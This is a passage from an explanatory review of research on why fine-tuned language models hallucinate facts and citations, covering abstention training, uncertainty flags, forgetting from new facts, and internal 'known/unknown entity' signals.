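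Other kinds of training can interfere. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on a benchmark. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models lost much of their factual accuracy when they learned to refuse unsafe requests before learning to abstain, but kept it when the order was reversed.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model in the two stages that Schulman proposed, first on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions and then with reinforcement learning. For unanswerable questions, the training answers contain an abstention followed by a request for the missing information. This request is useful when the question is incomplete, but a user can't supply a reference that the model never learned.

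### UNITref and its list of doubtful claims

A model that abstains on a whole answer also leaves out the parts it would have gotten right. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this with UNITref, which keeps each training answer unchanged and adds a section on the claims that may be wrong. UNITref uses the same uncertainty scores as UNITcut, based on claim-conditioned probability (CCP), and treats the same top quarter of claims as uncertain. If an answer has one to ten uncertain claims, the added section lists them. If it has none, the section contains a statement of confidence in the answer, and if it has more than ten, the section contains a statement of doubt about most of the answer.

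In one example, an answer about Paris ends by expressing doubt that the city contains the Palace of Versailles and that it has over 3 million people. Both claims are false, so a reader who checked only those two would catch the errors.

To test the flags, Wu and colleagues used balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{uncertain claims flagged}}{\text{all uncertain claims}}+\frac{\text{certain claims not flagged}}{\text{all certain claims}}\right)$$

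Balanced accuracy was between 57% and 72% for the models trained on LFRQA, with or without LIMA. Flagging at random gives 50% on average, as does flagging everything or nothing, so the models had learned to predict their own uncertainty to some extent.

The researchers then replaced "uncertain" and "certain" in the formula with "false" and "true". Balanced accuracy was now only 50% to 55%, averaging 53.5% on biographies and 52.0% on WildHalu. Suppose a model flags 12 of 40 false claims and 15 of 60 true ones. It has flagged 30% of the false claims and left 75% of the true ones unflagged, so its balanced accuracy is the average, 52.5%. A flagged claim is then false 44% of the time, compared with 40% for a claim picked at random, so the flags barely help a reader find false claims.

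Models trained on LIMA alone did about as well as chance, at 51% and 52% for Llama-3.1-8B and 49% and 52% for Qwen2.5-14B. This is probably because only LIMA's 171 information-seeking answers were suitable for CCP, which left few examples to learn from.

The flags made no statistically significant difference to the truthfulness of the answers, and overall the models guessed about as much as before. Truthfulness rose in 13 of 16 comparisons when the data included LIMA but in only 4 of 16 when they did not. Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference, and it may be chance. The missing-abstentions explanation might have led us to expect the flags to help, but they came after the answer, so the model never had to learn to leave a claim out.

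### Why uncertainty is a poor guide to error

To estimate how good flags based on CCP could become, Wu and colleagues calculated the CCP uncertainty of every claim in the test answers and found the cutoff that best separated true claims from false ones. They could choose this cutoff only because they knew which claims were false, and even then balanced accuracy was between 57% and 66%. This is the upper limit for CCP with a single cutoff, though another measure of uncertainty might do better.

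The models fell several points short of the ceiling because they predicted their own CCP scores imperfectly and the cutoff used in training was not the best one. For the models trained on LIMA alone, the ceiling was about 61% to 62%, so the scores contained some useful information that the models hadn't learned to report.

The much larger gap, between the ceiling and 100%, arises because a model can be certain and wrong, as Becker and colleagues' base model was about dark matter. An early error can also make a later one look certain. In Wu and colleagues' example, a model works out 2 + 2 as 3 and then adds 1 to get 4. CCP may show little uncertainty about the wrong final answer because it follows from the earlier mistake. Conversely, an uncertain guess is sometimes right.

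### Asking who wrote a reference

In a separate conversation, earlier text can't make a false claim look certain. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used separate conversations to check titles that models had produced. Six models each listed 1,000 titles of books and articles on computer science. The researchers counted a title as fabricated if an exact-match Bing search found nothing. The share of fabricated titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for Llama 2 13B.

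They then tried two ways of detecting the fabrications without a search. The direct method was to ask the model ten times whether the work exists. The indirect method was to ask who wrote it in three separate conversations, then have the model rate how much the lists of names overlapped. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model named Mark Braverman and three others in one conversation, and Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another. The lack of overlap suggests that the model had not learned of any such survey.

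For GPT-4, the indirect questions had an AUC of 0.878 and the best direct question had an AUC of 0.887. AUC is the probability that a real title gets a higher score than a fabricated one, so 0.5 is chance. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and combining the two kinds worked best for every model. Neither kind was effective for the smaller Llama 2 models, and the 7B version had the worst results.

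The check fails when an invented title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and all three times named as its authors Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also reject real works whose authors the model hasn't learned. This could happen often, since Topaz and colleagues found that even references to real papers had the right author list only about half the time.

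Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hallucination is partly a problem of how models generate text, because the larger models could often identify their own fabrications when asked. That conclusion is reasonable for GPT-4, but the study doesn't show what SFT contributed because it tested only finished models. The researchers also describe this method of detecting fabrications as only partly reliable and too expensive for practical use.

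Looking a work up in a database is more reliable when one is available. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 papers and asked for complete references. With web search alone, 28.2% were entirely correct, and the model sometimes miscorrected unfamiliar names, turning Ma'mon Abu Hammad into Manal Abu Hammad. When the model only had to find each paper in a database and software copied the entry directly into a file, 82.7% were entirely correct. Most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong paper rather than getting details wrong.

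### One doubtful citation under three kinds of training

Suppose the base model has learned that glial cells migrate but not that Klämbt wrote about it in 2009. After fine-tuning, a user asks whether the cells that form heart valves move. The model has learned that they do but has no source to cite. The reference to Hartmann in the table is invented.

| Training | Training answer about glial cells | Possible answer about heart valves |
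|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | Glial cells can migrate (Klämbt, 2009). | Yes, they move in from the heart's inner lining (Hartmann, 2011). |
| Abstention on the whole answer | I don't know. | I don't know. |
| Flagging | Glial cells can migrate (Klämbt, 2009). I am not sure about the reference. | Yes, they move in from the heart's inner lining (Hartmann, 2011). I am not sure about the reference. |

Suppose a model is asked 100 such questions, and it knows the main fact for 80 of them but a suitable reference for only 10 of those 80. After plain SFT, a model that cites a source every time would give 80 correct main facts and 90 guessed references. Perfect abstention training would remove all 90 guesses, but it would also remove 70 of the correct facts.

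Flagging keeps all 80 facts and all 90 guessed references. If every guess is wrong and the model flags 30% of its false claims, as in the earlier illustration, it flags 27 references and leaves 63 without a warning. A reader who trusts the flags may then believe those 63 more readily than if there were no flags. The model could flag a higher share of false citations, because a base model is often very unsure of a surname and year, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure that share separately.

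If the trainer can tell in advance that the model doesn't know the Klämbt reference, the simplest fix is to delete the reference and keep the sentence about migration, as UNITcut would. The model could then learn to state the fact about heart valves without citing a source.

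## Measurements inside the model

A test before fine-tuning can show whether a model learned a fact. If the model gets that fact wrong after fine-tuning, it may have lost the fact, or it may still store it but no longer retrieve it. Researchers have to measure the model's weights and internal activity to tell which happened. Such measurements can also show whether a model has any internal sign that it is guessing.

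The models in these studies are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward parts seem to store many of the model's facts. At every layer, each token has a *representation*, which is a long list of numbers. The representation at the last token of "Marie Curie" contains much of the information the model can retrieve about her.

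### Training only part of the model

Kaplan and colleagues used SLiCK to identify 8,000 questions that Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, could already answer reliably and 8,000 that it never got right. They then fine-tuned the model on both sets. Its accuracy on held-out questions that it could originally answer reliably peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown answers. They repeated the training with some of the weights frozen.

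| Weights that could change | Unknown training answers learned | Known training answers correct | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown questions in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers largely avoided forgetting, but the model also learned almost none of the new facts. That suits a trainer who only wants to teach a format. Training parts of the feed-forward layers gave results in between. With one part trained, the model learned 24% of the unknown answers and scored 88.3% on the held-out questions. With another, it learned 9% and scored 91.8%. So forgetting depended mostly on how many new facts the model learned.

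It is less clear that freezing works in bigger models. In an appendix on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, Kaplan and colleagues write that training all of the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, and that they had to train just a single attention matrix to prevent it. They give no figures for those models, and the results they refer to are from the small model, where training all of the attention weights did slightly better than training any single matrix.

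### Self-distillation

Sometimes the trainer does want the model to learn new facts. For this case, Kaplan and colleagues used *self-distillation*, which penalises a model for drifting from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model on known questions for one epoch, saved a frozen copy as the "teacher", and continued on all the questions with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\!\left(p^{\text{teacher}}_{\tau}\,\|\,p^{\text{student}}_{\tau}\right)$$

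The second term, averaged over tokens, measures how far the probabilities of the model in training (the "student") have moved from the teacher's. The temperature τ sharpens or flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The model can still learn facts the teacher didn't know under the new loss. Suppose the training answer places the invented city of Bergadena in Greece, but the teacher gives Greece 20%, Italy 40% and Spain 40%. Plain SFT pushes Greece towards 100%. With λ and τ both equal to 1, the new loss is lowest halfway between the training answer and the teacher's probabilities, at 60% for Greece and 20% each for Italy and Spain. Greece is now the top answer, so the model has learned the fact, but the other countries remain plausible.

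In the experiment (with λ = 1 and τ = 0.5), the model learned 93.4% of the unknown answers and kept 90.8% accuracy on the held-out questions, about 2 points below the peak. Methods that limit changes to the weights preserved much less of this accuracy. A penalty for moving away from an earlier set of weights left it at 80.9%, and LoRA left it at 83.4% at best. With LoRA, the model also learned about 95% of the unknown answers, so the method can teach many new facts if training lasts long enough. This weakens the impression from Ghosh and colleagues' much shorter LoRA runs that the method leaves a model's stored facts mostly unchanged.

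### A million invented cities

To find out why new facts displace old ones, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. They named some places by recombining pieces of real names (Bergamo and Pasadena gave Bergadena), discarding any that matched real places. They gave others random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions, countries and training settings were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned every new fact.

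A million places with name-like names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points. Places with random identifiers lowered it by only 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand to a million. Replacing the real countries with invented names or codes made almost no difference, so the harm came from the names of the places.

The team then replaced one or two tokens in each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers, and trained the model on 10,000 places of each kind. Before any fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to compare the places' representations with those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

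| Type of place name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are strong evidence against the limited-capacity explanation, since a million codes should fill up a model as much as a million names. They are weaker evidence against a change in behaviour, because the damage from learning to answer without recall could depend on what the new places are called, which Kaplan and colleagues assume it does not. A model can easily tell a random code from a city, so it could learn to answer without recall for codes and still recall facts about Milan as before. This separation becomes harder the more a new place resembles a real one, which would also produce the graded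 results in the table.

Measurements of the model's representations support the interference account here. If the model had only learned a bad answering habit, its representations of real places such as Milan need not have changed. In the middle of the network, these representations shifted by about 5% in the first epoch, whatever the model was learning. The shift then stayed at about 5% if the new places were labelled with codes, but grew to about 11% if the labels were name-like. With self-distillation, it stayed near 5% even for name-like labels.

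### The memory model

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified memory, in which each fact links a *key* (the representation of the place) to an answer. Each country has a score for each place, and the highest score wins. If training adds a new place *j* with answer *a*, the score of country *y* for an old place *h* changes by

$$\delta_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a}-\bar u_j\rangle\;\rho_{jh}$$

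where η is the learning rate, *u*_y is the vector for country *y*, ū_j is the average of the country vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities for the new place, and ρ_jh is the overlap between the two keys. The middle factor decides how strong the push is and which countries gain from it, and the overlap decides how much of it reaches the old fact.

For example, let the country vectors have length 1 and be unrelated to one another, and let η be 0.5. The model gives Bergadena a 10% chance of being in Greece and a 50% chance of being in Italy, and the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes two of Milan's scores:

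$$\text{Greece: } 0.5\times(1-0.1)\times0.7=+0.315\qquad \text{Italy: } 0.5\times(0-0.5)\times0.7=-0.175$$

Italy's lead over Greece shrinks by 0.49. If the lead was 2, five such cities would be enough to make the model place Milan in Greece. With a code whose overlap with Milan is 0.1, each new fact reduces the lead by only 0.07, so it would take 29 facts to cause the same mistake.

In the experiment the new places were spread evenly over many countries, so most of the pushes cancel. What remains behaves like random noise, and the probability of forgetting is roughly

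$$\Pr[\text{forget } h]\approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right),\qquad S_h=\sum_{j}\rho_{jh}^2$$

Here *m*_h is the correct answer's lead before fine-tuning, *d* is the length of the vectors and *g* is a decreasing function. The model should lose facts with a small lead first, and it did. In the main experiment, accuracy fell from its level before fine-tuning by about 21 points on MaybeKnown questions and about 13 points on HighlyKnown ones.

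The formula does worse at comparing codes with names. A million codes with an average overlap of 0.45 give *S* a value of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45² = 202,500, while ten thousand names can't give more than 10,000, even if every overlap is 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the codes, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. This is probably because all representations in a model have a lot in common, which makes raw similarity a poor measure of how much two facts interfere. Kaplan and colleagues present their model as qualitative and say that it predicts only which condition will cause more forgetting, but the formula gets that prediction wrong here. The result counts against the formula more than against the idea of overlap. The derivation also assumes that no two new facts share an answer, which was plainly false in the experiment.

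### The Alpaca replication

Data about invented cities is very unlike instruction data, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. A larger model picked out the examples that contained facts and wrote short questions about them. The team held out 1,000 of these questions and measured accuracy on the 229 that the base model could answer reliably. For 200 instructions, a judge model also compared the fine-tuned models' answers with reference answers.

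| Training | Facts correct before | After 3 epochs | After 5 epochs | Answers preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 82.1% | 86.9% | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention only | 81.7% | 85.2% | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Kaplan and colleagues report a loss of 7.4 points (17 questions) from standard SFT, measured from its peak of 86.9% after three epochs. That peak was the highest value in any of the three runs, so measuring from it makes the later fall look as large as possible. Measured from the base model, the loss is 6 questions, which could easily be chance. If the team had stopped after three epochs, standard SFT would have scored higher than both remedies.

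The pattern resembles the one in the controlled experiments, and interference is probably not limited to quiz datasets. But the replication suggests that ordinary instruction tuning on a moderate amount of data causes little forgetting of this kind. LIMA has a fifteenth as many examples, though its answers are far longer, and nobody has run the same test on it.

### Facts the model never had

Every measurement so far concerns factual forgetting, the only kind of error that Kaplan and colleagues call hallucination. Their case against the imitation account therefore doesn't settle why a model invents a citation when it never knew a correct one, since training had no such knowledge to damage.

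The team could also have used the invented cities to study guessing, by asking about other codes that appeared nowhere in training and giving the model a way to decline. A model might pass the forgetting test by keeping everything it knew about Milan, yet still name a country for every unfamiliar code. Self-distillation would probably not fix this. The teacher has already been trained for an epoch to answer every question, so penalizing the model for departing from the teacher's outputs would tend to preserve the guessing.

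Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, measured both kinds of error in one setting. They trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, so they knew exactly which people were in each model's training data.

A model minimizes its average loss on people it has never read about by giving each attribute a probability that matches how common it is. If 50 universities are equally common, this baseline loss is ln 50, or about 3.9. A model that puts 60% on one university without evidence, and splits the rest evenly among the other 49, has an average loss of about 4.7. Loss above the baseline on unseen people is therefore a sign of overconfident guessing.

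The models' loss on unseen people rose above the baseline at about the time they began to learn facts about individuals. This happened without fine-tuning, and no training answer was unfamiliar in Schulman's sense, so it supports the view that hallucination is inherited from pretraining. But the models were less confident about unseen people than about people in their training data, so they had some internal signal that distinguished the two groups.

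When the model was then fine-tuned on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new ones. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, accuracy fell only as the model learned the new facts. The difference may come from the data, since half of Kaplan and colleagues' questions were familiar, while Zucchet and colleagues used only new people at first. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. When the model was fine-tuned on people it had rarely seen, there was no such collapse, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. This is close to what Gekhman and colleagues found for MaybeKnown questions.

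### Attention or stored facts

The two studies of attention during fine-tuning disagree. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed while the model was losing its old facts. They also reproduced the main results in a tiny network without attention, and concluded that new facts mostly corrupt the memories in the feed-forward layers.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that attention to the name of the person in the question declined along with accuracy. They invented 3,000 people with four attributes each and taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B about 2,000 of them through further pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000, except that the questions on one attribute were about the 1,000 people it had never seen. When they tested it on the remaining known people, accuracy on that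 attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy fell less on the other attributes and on questions about real facts from Wikidata.

Dang and colleagues tested whether attention was responsible by adding a penalty for changes in the output of the attention layers. Accuracy improved on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions, even though attention to names on the Wikidata questions fell further than it had without the penalty. Something about the attention layers matters, but the amount of attention on the name is at most part of the explanation.

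The two findings may be compatible, because the attention a name receives depends on both the attention weights and the representations they act on. If training distorts a name's representation in the feed-forward layers, later layers may attend to it less even though their attention weights have barely changed. This would fit Kaplan and colleagues' freezing results, where training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. This is a conjecture, since nobody has measured attention in those partly frozen models.

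Dang and colleagues also give the best evidence that much of the "forgotten" knowledge is still in the model. They trained a model first on questions about people it didn't know, then on questions about people it did know, which made up the last 20% of the data. It ended up nearly as accurate as a model trained only on known people, and clearly more accurate than one given the same examples in random order. The people in the test were in neither set of questions, so the model can't have relearned the facts about them. It must have kept those facts and regained access to them. Kaplan and colleagues say the same may be true of their own results.

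The study also found that unknown facts did more harm when the training data contained no known facts of the same type. Training on 100 unfamiliar death years did more damage than training on the same 100 mixed with 900 familiar ones. The references in a dataset like LIMA's may be closer to the first case, because a base model probably knows very few of them. If so, training on them could also make the model worse at recalling the references it did know.

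Dang and colleagues also found that the harm spread more through shared wording than through shared meaning. Training on one reasoning task with unknown facts lowered accuracy by 25.6 points on that task, 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Bracketed references look alike in every subject, so this result suggests that damage from references in one subject would spread easily to others. But Dang and colleagues, like Kaplan and colleagues, tested only facts the model had learned before fine-tuning.

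### Signals for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found an internal sign in base models that the model can't recall anything about a subject. Such a sign would make guessing easier to prevent. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

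They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as the sum of a few *directions* chosen from a large set. For each direction they compared how often it was active on the two kinds of name:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

A direction that is active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.65. The best directions were in the middle layers and distinguished unknown names from known ones for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Joordan", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and a counterpart was active on the real names.

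The next step was to see whether these directions affect what a model does. Ferrando and colleagues turned to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to abstain on some questions, and added a multiple of a direction *d* to the representation *x*:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x+\alpha d$$

Adding the "unknown" direction made the model abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it abstain when asked about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced abstention. Adding the "known" direction reduced abstention only slightly, but in one case led the model to give details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

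The directions came from the base model, yet they control a behaviour that the chat model learned later. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning uses an existing mechanism. This is plausible, but the added vectors were about twice as large as the representations, and adding vectors that large can have effects that never occur in normal use. Random directions of the same size served as a comparison. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

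### A default "can't answer" pathway

A similar mechanism exists in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, the model continues with "pickleball". When a user asks the same thing in a conversation, it responds with an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of such a person.

Researchers who traced the second response found a group of "can't answer" features, which are directions of the same general kind as in Gemma. The conversation format seems to activate them by default. Other features, called "known answer" features, respond to familiar names and answerable questions and suppress the first group. Michael Jordan's name activates these strongly, so the model answers "Basketball", but Batkin's name does not, so the model apologizes. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin,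 the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

In one example, the model was asked to name a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not co-author. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known name" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they held back the "can't answer" features. The model recognised his name but had no paper to go with it. Suppressing the "known" features strongly enough made the model decline for Karpathy too.

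In both this error and the borrowing that Ghosh and colleagues described, the model attaches a real item to the wrong subject. But the measurements point to a different fault, in which a familiar name prematurely switches off the model's mechanism for declining to answer.

The evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity to have interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, whereas the corresponding intervention in Gemma did produce abstentions about a famous player. So the account of Haiku is probably incomplete, or the two models differ.

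### Models trained without abstentions

Both chat models had learned to abstain during fine-tuning, but LIMA's training data, as described, contain no abstentions. LLaMA 65B probably had a signal for unknown names, though this is untested. If it did, a confident answer followed whenever the signal was active in LIMA's training, so the model had no examples linking the signal to abstention. LIMA would then have no counterpart to Haiku's default pathway, and it would invent facts about an unfamiliar name, as in the pickleball example, but in better prose.

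Kang and colleagues' relabelling experiments fit this explanation, because when abstentions were placed at random, their model had no consistent link between such a signal and "I don't know" to learn.

Becker and colleagues' controlled comparison is harder to explain by a signal that depends only on the name in the prompt. The comparison varied only the familiarity of the claims in the answers, so such a signal would have been equally useful to all the models. If an internal signal explains why the models abstained at such different rates, it has to track whether the model can recall the next detail, not just whether it recognises the name.

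Citations like AliceD's also require that finer kind of signal, because the model may know the subject but not the reference. A model with only a signal for familiar subjects would be in the same position as Haiku with Karpathy. Because the subject is familiar, nothing would stop the model from supplying a reference. This may be why models abstain fairly readily on obscure people and still invent sources for ordinary statements, but nobody has checked this.

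A first test would take a base model in which the directions are already known, such as Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tune separate copies on unmodified LIMA, LIMA without its unfamiliar claims, and LIMA with well-placed abstentions. If the "unknown" direction weakened only in the copy trained on unmodified LIMA, training on unfamiliar claims would be damaging the signal. If the direction stayed equally strong in all three copies but led to abstention only in the one trained with abstentions, the other two would still have the signal but lack a connection from it to the output.

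In a second test, researchers could examine the model's representation just after an opening bracket, before it writes a surname. They could check whether a simple classifier can use that representation to distinguish sentences for which the base model can supply a real reference from those for which it can't. If it can, they could run the classifier again after fine-tuning on citations like AliceD's. Counting the invented references in answers from models trained with self-distillation would also be useful, since the published tests of that method cover only short factual questions and a judge's preferences.
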